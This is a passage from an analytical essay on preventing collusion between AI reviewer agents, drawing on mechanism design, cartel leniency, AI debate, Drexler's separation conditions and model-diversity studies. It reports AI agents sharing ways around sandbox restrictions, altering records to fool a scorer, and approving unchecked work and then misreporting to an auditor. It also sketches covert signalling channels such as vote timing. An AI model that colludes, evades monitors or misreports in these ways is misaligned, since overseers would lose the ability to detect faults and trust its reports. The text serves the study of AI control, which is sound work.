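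The difference is largest when the agents have similar information, for example when two reviewers have read the same accident report. If agents can't collude, a principal can compare their reports and penalise suspicious mismatches. Crémer and McLean showed in 1988 that even a slight correlation between the agents' information generally lets the principal learn all of it without leaving them any profit from holding it privately. But agents who can talk will match their reports before submitting them. Laffont and Martimort's *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (2000) shows that the principal then has to accept a less efficient outcome.

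Laffont also considers the case where the correlation is nearly perfect. If the colluding agents know each other's information, the principal can do no better than it would against a single agent that knew everything and maximised the sum of their utilities. Two such reviewers are as hard to control as if they had merged. If the agents have to collude without knowing each other's information, the principal can do almost as well as if it knew everything itself. The designers therefore benefit from whatever the reviewers don't know about each other, but two copies of one model with the same files may know nearly everything about each other.

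Whether incentives can prevent a side deal also depends on how the agents arrange it. In *Modeling collusion as an informed principal problem*, one of the agents proposes the deal without a go-between. If the agents collude only after accepting the principal's contract, the principal can take the contract that would serve it best with honest agents and make it collusion-proof, so the possibility of collusion does not leave the principal worse off.

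### Rewards and fines for Growth and Caution

Suppose the designers promise a reward to any reviewer that reports a proposed trade, and block both projects once it is reported. Keeping quiet is worth 6 points to the reviewer, so the reward has to exceed 6. If the same kind of trade is available every week and a single report would end the series, the reward has to be much larger. An agent that values each week 0.9 times as much as the week before values the series at 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 points, so the reward has to exceed 60.

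The designers could instead look for deals themselves and fine both agents. If they detect a deal with probability q in time to cancel both projects, each agent expects 6(1 − q) − qF points from it, where F is the fine. The deal is unprofitable if

F > 6(1 − q) / q.

If the designers find out only after the projects have gone ahead, the agents keep their 6 points, so the fine has to exceed 6/q.

| Chance of detection | Fine needed if the projects can be cancelled | Fine needed if they can't |
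|---|---|---|
| 50% | more than 6 | more than 12 |
| 20% | more than 24 | more than 30 |
| 5% | more than 114 | more than 120 |

Large fines are dangerous if the designers sometimes accuse honest reviewers. Suppose they detect 20% of deals in time but also fine 5% of honest pairs. An honest agent then loses 0.05F on average, so the fine has to exceed 4.8 / (0.2 − 0.05) = 32 before a deal is worse than honesty. With a fine that large, an honest agent loses an average of 1.6 points per review and might start vetoing good projects that could look like part of a trade. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) warn in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that heavy sanctions can deter legitimate cooperation in this way.

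Designers can also reduce the agents' payoffs without having to detect deals. If each agent loses 3 points whenever a project passes, A is worth 7 to Growth and −7 to Caution, and B is the reverse. The two agents' interests are now exactly opposed, so no trade or lottery helps both. The drawback is that the penalty also applies to good projects, so a harmless project worth 2 points to each agent would no longer pass.

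### The race to confess

Competition authorities fine cartels but spare the first member to confess. Suppose the designers fine both reviewers 24 points when a deal is revealed, but spare whichever reports it first and give no reward. Growth assigns probability x to Caution reporting. If Growth stays silent, its expected payoff is 6(1 − x) − 24x points. If it reports, it is fined only if Caution reports first. When both report, each is first half the time, so Growth's expected payoff is −12x. Growth therefore does better by reporting if x is above one third.

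Leniency of this kind works only if the partners distrust each other. If Growth and Caution are each confident that the other will stay silent, the deal survives. Rival executives often have good reason to distrust each other, but two copies of one model may have less.

Idowu and colleagues describe how leniency has worked against human cartels. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion for a long-running price cartel. MAN had revealed the cartel and so avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco got smaller reductions for cooperating. The US promises amnesty from criminal prosecution to the first firm that confesses. Experience in US financial regulation also suggests that paying informants a share of the fines can greatly increase the number of useful tips.

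Such cases are good evidence that leniency exposes cartels. It is much harder to know how many it prevents, because nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden. A rise in confessions might mean that authorities are catching a larger share of cartels, or that more cartels exist.

Chica and colleagues (2024) simulated competing platforms that set their prices by Q-learning, and without intervention the platforms learned to collude. When the researchers penalised any platform that charged more than the market average, collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. High prices are easy to observe, so nobody had to prove that an agreement existed. The closest equivalent for reviewers is the charge on every project that passes. Both measures also punish innocent behaviour that resembles collusion.

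Banerjee (2023) proposed protecting the first seller that breaks a cartel by cutting its price. If the others retaliate with price cuts, the authority tops up that seller's revenue. Every seller then wants to cut its price first, so the cartel collapses and the authority never has to pay. This would be hard to copy for reviewers, because they retaliate with vetoes, which honest reviewers also cast. The designers might end up compensating Growth whenever Caution vetoed a proposal for good reason.

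Agents can also exploit rewards for reporting by staging deals in order to report them. Suppose a report earns 7 points and the reported partner loses none. Growth can propose a trade for Caution to report, and they can swap roles the next time. Each earns an average of 3.5 points per staged deal without doing anything useful.

A fine larger than the reward makes it unprofitable for the agents to take turns reporting each other, but they can still profit if the one that reports compensates the other with an approval. If the agent that reports gains 7 points and its partner loses 8, each loses half a point on average by taking turns. After Growth has collected its 7 points, however, it can approve an inspection programme, which takes 4 points from Growth and gives Caution 10. Growth ends up 3 points ahead and Caution 2, as long as nobody notices the compensation. If they can spread such compensation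 over many projects, the fine has to be at least 17.5 points to stop them.

Even that fine deters only an agent with something to lose. Idowu and colleagues point out that operators can easily copy, reset or slightly modify AI agents, so it may be unclear which agent is responsible for a past offence. If one of two reviewers is due for replacement, the pair could agree to let that one take all the fines.

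An agent may also accuse an honest partner, so the designers need a way to check accusations. They can look up votes and messages, but an agent's account of what it inferred about its partner is much harder to verify. If the deal is tacit, the agents may have nothing to confess, because two agents that drifted into taking turns may have no internal representation of an agreement.

### What a fine means to an AI agent

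Regulators can threaten company executives with fines and prison because executives already care about keeping their money and freedom. The designers of AI agents have to find something that matters to an agent in the same way.

During training, the reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the network, making behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. The agent doesn't have to want the reward or know that fines exist. If auditors catch 20% of deals in time and the fine is 25 points, deals lose an average of 0.2 points, and training should make them rarer. But another kind of deal that auditors catch only 5% of the time would still earn an average of 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 25 = 4.45 points. Training would then teach the agents to make deals that are harder to detect.

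After training, a fine is only a number in the text the agent reads. It has an effect only if the agent's instructions or earlier training lead it to take such numbers into account. Models differ a lot in how strongly they respond. Cahyono's 10-point penalty mostly stopped one model from approving unchecked work but had much less effect on the two others.

The threat of replacement works only on an agent that cares about what happens after it is replaced. A Caution agent that wants fewer accidents has a reason to avoid being replaced by a laxer reviewer, but no reason to fear being replaced by an identical one. The threat may also do harm, because if both agents want to avoid replacement, they share an interest in hiding each other's faults.

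Designers could also reward an agent with things that serve its goals, such as computing power or a project it wants. Suppose they promise to pass project B if Caution reports a trade. Caution would gain 10 points from this, compared with 6 from the trade, and the designers would lose 3 points instead of 6. Caution will prefer to report as long as it thinks the chance that the designers will keep their promise is above 60%. This method can work whatever the agent's goals are, but the designers need to know what those goals are.

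### Rewards that add up to zero

Designers can make two agents' training rewards exactly opposed by giving each agent its own score minus the other's. Project A alone then gives Growth 14 points and Caution −14, and B alone gives the opposite. Passing both gives each agent 0, so the trade no longer benefits either of them.

But exactly opposed rewards make the review system useless if both agents keep their vetoes. Whatever one agent gains from a project, the other loses, so one of them will veto any project that doesn't leave both at exactly 0. Such rewards are better suited to agents that argue a case before a separate decision-maker than to agents that make the decision themselves.

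The best-known proposal of this kind is *AI safety via debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei published in 2018. Two AI agents argue before a human judge, whose verdict is a win for one and a loss for the other. Each agent therefore has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and the hope is that the judge will recognise a mistake when it is pointed out, even one they couldn't have found alone. In the company, Caution could argue against project A and Growth could argue for it, while the designers or an independent judge decided. Any deal that raised Growth's chance of winning would lower Caution's by the same amount. The protection depends on how well the judge can tell a real mistake from a persuasive accusation.

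Small additions to the reward can make a deal profitable again. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the trainers also give each debater 0.1 points for keeping the debate short. The two agents could then agree to say almost nothing and leave the judge to guess. With even odds of winning, each would expect 0.1 points, compared with 0 from a long debate at the same odds.

A larger problem is that rewards don't determine goals. An agent that has won many debates may want to win them, or it may instead want to sound convincing, please the judge or stay in operation, all of which accompanied winning during training. Two agents could both want these things, and two debaters built on the same underlying model share many tendencies from before debate training. Designers can write exactly opposed rewards in one line of code, but that doesn't give them the agents with exactly opposite goals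 that Yudkowsky had in mind.

Zero-sum training could still be useful when the agents' goals are only roughly opposed. An agent trained to attack an opponent's errors may keep doing so out of habit, and to make a deal it would have to notice a small shared gain and act against that habit. This seems a reasonable protection for two reviewers at a company, but it would be much weaker for agents capable enough to work out that they both lose if someone shuts down the whole system.

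### How parties undid the rivalry between branches

American politics offers a precedent for agents with opposed official roles but compatible interests. In the 2006 article "Separation of Parties, Not Powers", the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that political parties had undone much of the rivalry between the branches that Madison relied on. According to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, they thought it a fantasy to expect Congress to defend its powers against a president whose party controls Congress. One party has controlled the government more often than not since 1832.

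Levinson and Pildes didn't expect the courts to fill the gap, because judges generally uphold what a president does if Congress has authorised or silently accepted it. They proposed giving the minority party more power to investigate, such as by issuing subpoenas.

New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* cites three congressional investigations as evidence: Watergate, domestic spying by the CIA and FBI in 1975, and the Iran-Contra affair. Each time, Democrats controlled Congress and a Republican was president.

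The law professor Cass Sunstein admired the article but thought it might be overstated in places. Senator Arlen Specter, a Republican committee chairman, had tried to protect Congress's power under a Republican president, with little success. Elinson (2023), in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, objects that scholars who focus on fights between parties underestimate the fights within them. Elinson argues that knowing whether one party controls both branches isn't enough to predict how they will behave, drawing on the impeachments of Clinton and Trump and on attempts to reform immigration, healthcare and social security.

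For two AI reviewers, any interest they share across their roles can act like a party. Growth and Caution might both want more computing power, or both want the review system to continue. Suppose a record of smooth approvals would win them a larger computing budget, worth 5 points to each. The deal is then worth 11 points to each reviewer instead of 6, so a reward of 7 points for reporting it is no longer enough. Designers who count only the points they assigned to the roles will set the reward too low.

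The designers could also adapt the remedy that Levinson and Pildes proposed by giving a third agent, which gains nothing from a larger budget, the right to read the reviewers' records and refer cases to people. This agent may be worth adding even if it understands the projects less well than the reviewers do. Laffont cites work by Kofman and Lawarrée on why a principal might add an external auditor who knows less than the internal one but whom the firm hasn't captured.

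The comparison with parties is imperfect. Politicians join parties because they need them to win elections, which AI agents don't have to do. Designers also choose their agents' training and rewards and can test each agent before giving it a vote, whereas Madison couldn't choose whom the voters would elect. But a senator's party is public, while an interest shared by two AI agents may go unnoticed until it changes their votes. American parties also created a new rivalry when they weakened the old one, because the party out of power gains by exposing the other's misconduct. Two AI reviewers with a common interest have no such rival unless the designers add one.

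## Keeping agents apart: limits on communication, memory and similarity

Designers who can't remove the agents' incentive to make a deal can try to stop them from reaching one. Growth and Caution can swap approvals only if each can tell that a swap is available and has some reason to rely on it. Limits on what agents can say, see and remember make both harder. Unlike rewards, these limits don't require designers to know what the agents value.

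In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019), an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, made a detailed case for this approach. The book answers the objection that using very capable AI systems to help with safety problems would fail if the systems colluded, because people would be relying on some systems to check other systems' answers. Drexler replied that collusion gets harder as the systems become more numerous, know different things and take on more adversarial roles. People could then get trustworthy answers from a group of systems without trusting any one of them.

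The 2019 report listed five conditions that disrupt collusion. A post that Drexler published in 2022 added a sixth, constrained communication.

| Condition | How it hinders a deal |
|---|---|
| Many agents | More of them have to agree |
| Sensitivity to defectors | One agent that refuses can ruin the deal |
| Different histories and adversarial objectives | Agents find it harder to predict each other |
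| Constrained communication | Agents can't easily make offers |
| Single decisions with limited visibility | Agents can't reward or punish earlier votes |
| No shared knowledge of the situation | Agents may not know that a deal is available |

Adding agents makes collusion less likely only under the right voting rule. Suppose each reviewer would join a deal with probability 0.8, independently of the others. If every reviewer has a veto, all of them must join for the deal to succeed, and the chance of that is 64% with two reviewers, 33% with five and 11% with ten. But if five reviewers decide by majority, only three have to join, and the chance that at least three would is 94%, which is worse than with two reviewers who each have a veto.

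A commenter on the 2022 post raised a similar problem, pointing out that dictators often purge their inner circles to keep them small, because a rebel in a large circle can more easily gather enough supporters for a coup. Drexler answered that defectors make large conspiracies harder. Both can be right, since a coup needs the support of only part of the circle, while a deal among reviewers with vetoes needs all of them to agree.

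However, vetoes can block good projects. If each honest reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of good projects, independently of the others, two reviewers block about 10% of them and ten block about 40%.

Different objectives may make agents less predictable to each other, but they can also give agents something to trade, as they did for Growth and Caution.

Limits on communication work better against complicated bargains than simple ones. To merge their goals, two agents have to agree on how much weight each goal gets and perhaps exchange evidence. But if they already understand the idea of swapping approvals, they need only a yes or a no. Even a narrow channel allows that, since a review form with ten yes-or-no boxes can carry 1,024 different messages.

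An agent that makes a single decision and forgets it can't take turns with anyone. Hiding the wider situation from agents also helps prevent bargaining, even if they trust each other completely. Suppose Growth votes on inspection programmes without knowing what Caution is reviewing, and a production line is waiting for Caution's vote only a quarter of the time. Even if Growth were certain that Caution would return the favour, approving a programme would be worth 0.25 × 10 − 4 = −1.5 points to Growth.

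Drexler thought designers would want most of these arrangements anyway, because competing systems produce better proposals and a varied set of critics catches more mistakes. It is also natural to apply a fixed model to one problem after another and give it only the information each problem requires. Many AI tools worked roughly this way in 2019. Agents that keep notes and work together for days are more useful for it, but they no longer meet several of the conditions.

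The argument is that some arrangement of agents prevents collusion, contrary to the common view that none could. One arrangement that fails therefore doesn't refute it, as Drexler stressed in the 2022 post. Designers also can't conclude from it that a particular system is safe from collusion. Growth and Caution clearly meet only one of the six conditions, which is that a deal fails unless both join. There are only two of them, they can talk, they meet every week, and they may run on the same model.

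Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* places the six conditions inside a larger organisation. Competing AI models propose and criticise plans, and people choose among the plans with advice from other AI systems. Specialised agents then carry out the chosen plans in small steps, while another group monitors budgets and milestones. Reviewers that colluded would still have to mislead the people who choose the plans.

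### Would smarter agents cooperate anyway?

Yudkowsky doubted that people could get twenty far smarter systems to betray each other. In the same exchange, he said the systems would only have to decide against betrayal, not devise an ingenious strategy. Each could imagine the range of minds the others might have and cooperate if enough of those minds would cooperate too.

This is the silent cooperation through mutual prediction described earlier. Cutting off messages or erasing memories does little to stop it, because all the reasoning happens inside each agent. In 2019, Drexler considered a worst case in which a superintelligent system might infer from very little evidence that others like it exist, and they might all make decisions in a way that leads them to collude. He replied that systems able to infer so much would also infer that they face judges and competitors unlike themselves, and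 would see that deception was risky. But this reply assumes that at least some of those judges and competitors would refuse to collude, which is the point in dispute.

Drexler also complained that nobody had set out the argument for inevitable collusion. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in 2015 that it seemed to rest on many unstated assumptions, and seven years later Drexler had still not seen them stated. Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof. He wrote that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would surely include one that betrays the rest, but that the hard question was whether people could produce such a set by training enormous networks that nobody understands. He and Drexler therefore disagreed more about whether anyone could build suitable agents than about whether such agents could exist.

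Yudkowsky accepted that people might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but asked how those systems could stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that systems confined to tasks with fixed time and resources could still be excellent at engineering design, strategic planning and simulated contests between attackers and defenders. People could use them to build strong defences before more dangerous systems arrived, and to limit the resources such systems could get. A stronger system would then achieve little, whatever it planned.

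Another participant agreed that specialised systems could be strong enough, but doubted that careful researchers would find them before less careful ones built something more general. The participant guessed that finding them in time would take at least a hundred times the resources going into general systems. Conditions that prevent collusion don't help careful researchers finish first.

Yudkowsky would have preferred a single AI that thinks only about designing nanotechnology, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to think about minds. He still expected this to fail, but thought it safer than a group of AIs that watch each other, since such a group must constantly think about other minds and about deception. This is a serious objection to engineered disagreement of any kind. To catch Growth hiding a risk, Caution needs a good idea of what Growth wants and how it would pursue it, and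 Caution could use the same knowledge to work out what Growth would offer in exchange for an approval.

A company that wants a production line reviewed needs competent reviewers, but they don't have to hold off superintelligences. The company can therefore accept the limits on capability that Yudkowsky thought would make safe systems useless.

### Copies, pairs and large groups

One commenter on the 2022 post objected that copies of a single agent might cooperate by default, through superrational reasoning. The commenter wanted an agent that treats its copy as a stranger, but knew of no way to build one. They also doubted that anyone could restrict communication between models deployed on the internet. Finally, they noted that large language models share much of their knowledge because they learn from much of the same text.

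Drexler recommended treating several copies as a single source of information, so two copies wouldn't count as two reviewers, however different their instructions. Drexler added that some restrictions work even on copies. Copies that can't communicate can't coordinate on anything that depends on new information, and without a shared clock they can't act at the same moment or in a planned order. Designers can also save an agent's state just before it decides, then rerun it many times with different inputs. An agent that can't tell which run is real risks being caught if it deceives.

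The commenter wanted more than a claim that some arrangement works, because researchers have to decide which approaches are most likely to succeed. Drexler agreed that researchers must weigh the probabilities, but he saw separation as adding to work on making individual systems trustworthy, so they wouldn't have to choose between the two.

One participant in a forum discussion of the Open Agency Architecture, a plan for safe AI that relies on formal verification, took a middle position. The participant found Drexler's case convincing for large groups of agents with a carefully considered design. But for two players without such constraints, as in safety via debate, the participant agreed with Yudkowsky and expected the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the players became more superintelligent. Collusion is easiest to maintain between two agents, since each has only one other to predict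 and there is no third agent who could refuse.

Another of the participant's safeguards was to use AIs mainly where their cleverness affects speed but not correctness. Some programs search through a vast number of possible answers and check whatever they find. An AI can suggest where to look, and a bad suggestion wastes time but can't get a false answer past the check. A company could apply this to the parts of a review it can calculate. If software verifies that a production line stays below a fixed pressure limit, Growth gains nothing by bargaining for Caution's agreement on that point.

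### Mixing models and rotating partners

Most of the 2026 proposals apply one or more of Drexler's conditions to language models. Idowu and colleagues take theirs from the ways people have made markets and institutions resistant to collusion. Before 2012, three French mobile operators avoided offering low-cost plans. When a fourth, Free Mobile, entered the market, the three launched cheap brands to defend their share. Container shipping companies had been signalling price rises to each other through public announcements, and the European Commission made them stop publishing prices they weren't committed to. Regulators also rotate their staff so that inspectors don't gradually adopt the outlook of the industry they inspect.

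For AI agents, Idowu and colleagues propose mixing developers and training methods, regularly bringing in new agents, and changing which agents work together. They also propose giving agents different views of the situation, delaying or combining the feedback agents get, and identifying agents by pseudonyms that change over time. They ran no experiments on these proposals.

A small calculation gives some idea of how much rotation would be needed. Suppose projects like A and B both come up every week, Growth and Caution vote at the same time, and each values next week's points at 0.9 of this week's. An agent that breaks the deal gains 4 points now but loses 6 at every later meeting with the same partner. With a single partner, those later meetings are worth 6 × 9 = 54 points, so the deal holds easily. If each week's partner comes at random from a pool of m agents, they are worth only

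54 / m,

and breaking the deal pays once this is below 4. That takes a pool of at least 14. With a pool of three, 18 points are still at stake and rotation changes nothing.

The calculation also assumes that agents punish only the partner that let them down. If the project files name each voter, every agent in the pool can punish that partner, and the full 54 points are at stake again. Rotation therefore works much better with pseudonyms, and the designers can keep the real names for their own use. Rotation may not work at all if the pool consists of copies of one model, because an agent might treat them as a single partner.

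Idowu and colleagues cite the pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues in support of diversity. In those experiments, collusion weakened when the sellers differed in patience or in access to past prices, but differences in the technology behind the sellers had mixed results.

| Two sellers | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|
| Two similar language models | 22% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
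| A language model and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |

The larger language model, with 32 billion parameters, set a high price and the smaller one, with 14 billion, followed, so the difference in size gave them stable roles. Keppo and colleagues think the Q-learning program broke up the arrangement because it couldn't interpret the language model's price signals. A Q-learning program can't read a proposal for a production line, but the result suggests that differences in how agents decide matter more than differences in size.

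In Lee's markets with four sellers, much also depended on which language models took part. Gemini opened and settled at the highest prices, and mixed markets that contained it were more collusive than the corresponding single-model markets. Claude opened lower and followed its rivals down, and mixed markets that contained it were less collusive. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep any market from settling, but buyers gained little from this because GPT's prices tended to drift upwards. Designers who mix models would therefore have to test each combination, and retest it whenever a developer replaced one of the models.

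### Hiding information between branches

Agents can't use information they never receive to make a deal, and software can withhold information more reliably than a written rule can. *AgentCity*, the proposal that divides power among three branches, would limit what agents see through contracts that run as programs on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party can alter. The agents that make the rules would see how well work had gone but not the internal state of the software doing it. That software would receive the terms of its contract but not the debate behind them. The human adjudicators would see the audit trail and the votes but couldn't command either of the other branches.

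These limits separate the branches, but agents within the legislative branch would still deliberate and vote together, so two opposed agents there could trade votes much as Growth and Caution do. *AgentCity* offers other precautions for that branch, including a straw poll before discussion and a random speaking order.

So far the plan is mostly untested. The researchers set out 25 hypotheses in advance, with the results that would refute each one, but had run only a pilot with five agents and mock contracts when they published the proposal. The main experiment was to run 200 agents for 200 rounds. Halfway through, the researchers would add fifteen hostile agents, five of which would vote as a bloc by submitting identical rankings. Such voting is the easiest kind of collusion to spot, as they acknowledge, and smaller or more occasional alliances might escape detection.

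Even a successful experiment would provide little evidence about the effect of information limits alone. The planned comparisons add whole layers of government at a time, such as enforceable contracts or financial incentives, and none changes only what the branches can see. *AgentCity* also has no defence if most of the agents act against their owners' interests and the human adjudicators fail too.

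### Separate roles in a working system

Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, went further and built a system with separate roles. Waites argues that institutions get reliable results from unreliable people by dividing up tasks and information, and that software can enforce these divisions more strictly. For example, an academic reviewer who has promised not to find out who wrote a paper may look it up anyway, but an AI agent can't read a document if none of its tools can find it.

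The system writes documents. A Composer drafts the text, a Corroborator checks every claim against the sources, and a Critic judges the argument. The Critic has no access to the sources, because a reader who knows that good evidence exists may not notice that a draft fails to present it. Drafts go back to the Composer until the Corroborator finds every claim supported and the Critic gives a score of at least 85 out of 100.

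Waites ran the system on 474 small tasks, and it completed 69% of them. The Corroborator checked 733 documents and found unsupported claims in 52%. In the 98 projects with a full record of scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points between the first draft and the last.

One task was to summarize the main themes in a body of research, but the only source was a list of search results. The Composer first invented themes, and the Corroborator rejected the draft. Two attempts later, the Composer submitted a plain bibliography, and the Critic gave it 28 points. The Composer then refused to make up the missing content and suggested four alternatives, which scored 85.

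This shows that a system with enforced separation can work, at an average cost of $0.29 per completed task, but not that the separation made it work. Waites did not compare the system with a single agent doing every job or with agents told to ignore the sources, and used only Claude 4.5 models. The marks came from the Critic, and no outside experts checked the Corroborator's verdicts. Choosing at random with even odds would also produce the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents that Waites takes as a sign of real quality control. People also supervised the work throughout, and the system drafted most of its own evaluation.

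The agents had no reason to collude, since all three were there to produce a good document, but the restrictions would not have ruled it out. The Critic can't see the sources, but it reads every draft that the Corroborator passes, so a draft could carry a hidden offer to the Critic even if all its claims were supported.

### What separation costs

Groups often do badly when their members can't talk. *AgentCity* cites experiments by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and colleagues, in which people shared an easily exhausted resource. They achieved 37% of the possible efficiency without communication, and 97% to 100% when they could talk repeatedly and impose their own penalties. When a later study repeated the experiment with language models, the models reached full efficiency with agreements backed by penalties, but failed when they could only talk. So letting AI agents talk may not be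 enough to make their joint work succeed, and banning talk may do less harm than the results for people suggest.

Limiting communication can also keep reviewers from helping to fix a plan. Suppose moving project A to another building would remove the extra risk, making the project worth 8 points to Growth, 1 to Caution and 2 to the designers. If Caution can only approve or veto, it vetoes the original plan, and Growth may never learn what was wrong with it. The designers could read Caution's objections and pass on the useful ones, but this takes up the human time that the reviewers were meant to save.

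Separation can also weaken other safeguards. Idowu and colleagues note that an agent with few channels may find it harder to report a deal, so the rewards for reporting described earlier would have less effect. Evidence scattered among isolated agents takes more work to monitor. Agents may also find channels that nobody intended, such as the timing or order of their actions. For instance, Caution could signal its willingness to trade by waiting a minute before each vote, unless the software released all votes at fixed times.

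### Models that differ less than their labels

Using models from different developers helps only if the models really differ. The evidence on whether they do comes from honest mistakes, which are easier to measure than a willingness to collude. It is discouraging even for forecasting, where models have to judge events that no training text describes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for equivalent independent votes, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

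The correlation stayed just as high when the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. The researchers note that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that figure comes from other research, so the comparison is inexact. Forecasters also tend to be wrong together when something surprising happens, however differently they think, so the 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models' reasoning is.

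Labels can also make similar models look different. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, two models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong on a set of multiple-choice questions. Random choices among the wrong answers would have agreed a third of the time. One model was built to handle images and the other only text, but the image model had been developed from a closely related text model.

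These correlations matter for Drexler's hope that any one of several critics could expose a deception. In the main group of ten judges that Hossain and colleagues studied, the average correlation between errors was 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Among the three leading models it was 0.56. The table gives the chance that every critic misses a bad project if each misses 10% of bad projects. It uses a standard statistical model, the beta-binomial, in which some projects are harder than others for all the critics.

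| Critics | Independent | Correlation 0.21 | Correlation 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.9% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

At a correlation of 0.56, going from five critics to ten catches only about one more of every hundred bad projects. Under a veto rule, the five extra critics would also reject more good projects.

Models that make the same mistakes may still differ over whether to trust a partner, so designers should measure both kinds of similarity before relying on a pair. Hossain and colleagues recommend using examples with trusted answers to choose the voting method, because the right method depends on whether most judges share the errors or only a few make them. Designers could test deal-making in a similar way, by offering each candidate reviewer the same tempting trade in many separate runs and recording which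 reviewers accept together.

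## Telling a forbidden deal from a useful compromise, and detecting it

Some deals between Growth and Caution help the designers. In the earlier example, Growth moves project A to a safer building and settles for 8 points instead of 10, Caution drops its veto and gains 1, and the designers gain 2. But if the two agents swap approvals for A and B, the designers lose 6. A ban on every deal would rule out both, so designers have to decide which deals to forbid before they can try to detect them.

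### What counts as collusion

Some definitions of collusion require secrecy. According to *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), agents collude when they secretly coordinate in ways that depart from the designer's rules and benefit themselves at others' expense. In a 2026 forum discussion, one participant argued that secrecy alone separates collusion from cooperation. Suppose a monitor learns something unflattering about an agent. The monitor can help the agent by keeping quiet, or help the person in charge by reporting what it learned. Either way it cooperates with someone, but it has to hide something only if it keeps quiet, because it can tell the agent openly about a report.

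Several recent cases fit this definition poorly. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages on a German site over six weeks, sharing test answers and ways around their restrictions where anyone could read them. The 1,200 agents that METR investigated used a message board that nobody had approved, and some looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. Whenever they gave a reason for altering records, it was to fool the program that scored their tests, not to deceive people. In one of Cahyono's tests, colluding agents accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work without evidence, then told the auditor that the log they needed had not arrived. Designers would want to stop all of this even though the agents weren't hiding it from them. Secret planning also isn't always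 collusion, as when people plan a surprise party.

Other definitions rely on harm. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes collusion as covert or coordinated cooperation at the expense of competitors, consumers or society, and notes that it may be impossible to attribute intent to an AI system in the traditional sense. Foxabbott and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, leave out both secrecy and intent, because the harm is there without them. They compare two ways in which a group of agents might behave, π and π′. Behaviour π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if there are at least two colluders and at least one victim, and

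U_i(π′) > U_i(π) for every colluder i,

U_j(π′) < U_j(π) for every victim j,

where U is expected utility. It is strongly collusive if both π and π′ are also Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

If the designers count as one of the players, passing A and B instead of neither is weakly collusive, because each reviewer gains 6 points and the designers lose 6. In a single vote it isn't strongly collusive, since either reviewer would gain by breaking its promise. But in repeated reviews, where taking turns and constant vetoes can both be stable, taking turns can be strongly collusive even if the reviewers never exchange a message.

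Defining collusion as any cooperation that harms another party covers too much. If a monitor catches an agent trying to hack a data centre and a human auditor shuts the agent down, the monitor and the auditor have cooperated in a way that harms the agent. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) also object that Foxabbott and colleagues' definition relies on the agents' utilities, which language models may not have. Rose and colleagues instead let the operator specify which actions are harmful, and require that the colluding agents have communicated, if only by observing each other's past actions.

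A 2026 forum essay defended the view that collusion is simply cooperation that somebody doesn't like, and Idowu and colleagues similarly define it as cooperation in an undesired manner. In the essay's example, firms that agree to keep prices high have solved a coordination problem for themselves, and only their customers object. An agreement between AI companies to slow down training would have the same structure, and nobody could say whether it was collusion without judging how dangerous AI is. Critics replied that secrecy is a clearer test, and that developers could probably train models to avoid secret agreements. The essay's defender had some sympathy with this, because as long as people are more powerful than AI systems, the most dangerous coordination would have to be secret.

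*Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* offers a definition that better suits engineered disagreement, in which an agent colludes if it strays from its assigned role because of its interactions with other agents. This covers a Caution agent that approves a dangerous project in return for a favour, but also one that merely gives way in a discussion. It misses two copies that approve each other's projects without any contact because they reason alike.

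| What happens | Secret | Harms someone | Unwanted by the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents swap approvals for A and B in private | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agents record the same swap in the project file | No | Yes | Yes |
| Growth moves project A to another building | No | No | No |
| Caution privately reports a fault that Growth hid | Yes | Yes, Growth | No |

Banning only secret deals would permit the recorded swap, while banning all harmful cooperation would prevent Caution from reporting Growth. The last column sorts the four cases correctly, but it would be a poor instruction because an agent can't know in advance what its designers will turn out to dislike.

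### Reasons to welcome compromise

A rule that is too strict can also do harm by blocking compromises between opposed values, which can do a lot of good. In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik imagines a robotics company whose training method is extremely effective but makes its robots suffer. Campaigners want to ban it. The legislature allows the method only where the company can show an ethics committee a clear need. The company keeps the method for its most important uses, and far fewer robots suffer. Tomasik recommends compromise even to people who see no value in the other side's goals, because it gets them more of what they want.

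Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that if only a narrow range of futures would be close to the best possible, people are most likely to reach one through trade between different moral views. Suppose most people want a pleasant civilisation close to today's ideals, and a minority wants as much happiness as possible. If the majority had the Milky Way and the minority had every other reachable galaxy, both would get nearly everything they hoped for. The same resources can sometimes serve two views, as in a society whose members are both very happy and very wise. People who care about the welfare of digital minds could also bargain with an indifferent majority for better treatment of those minds.

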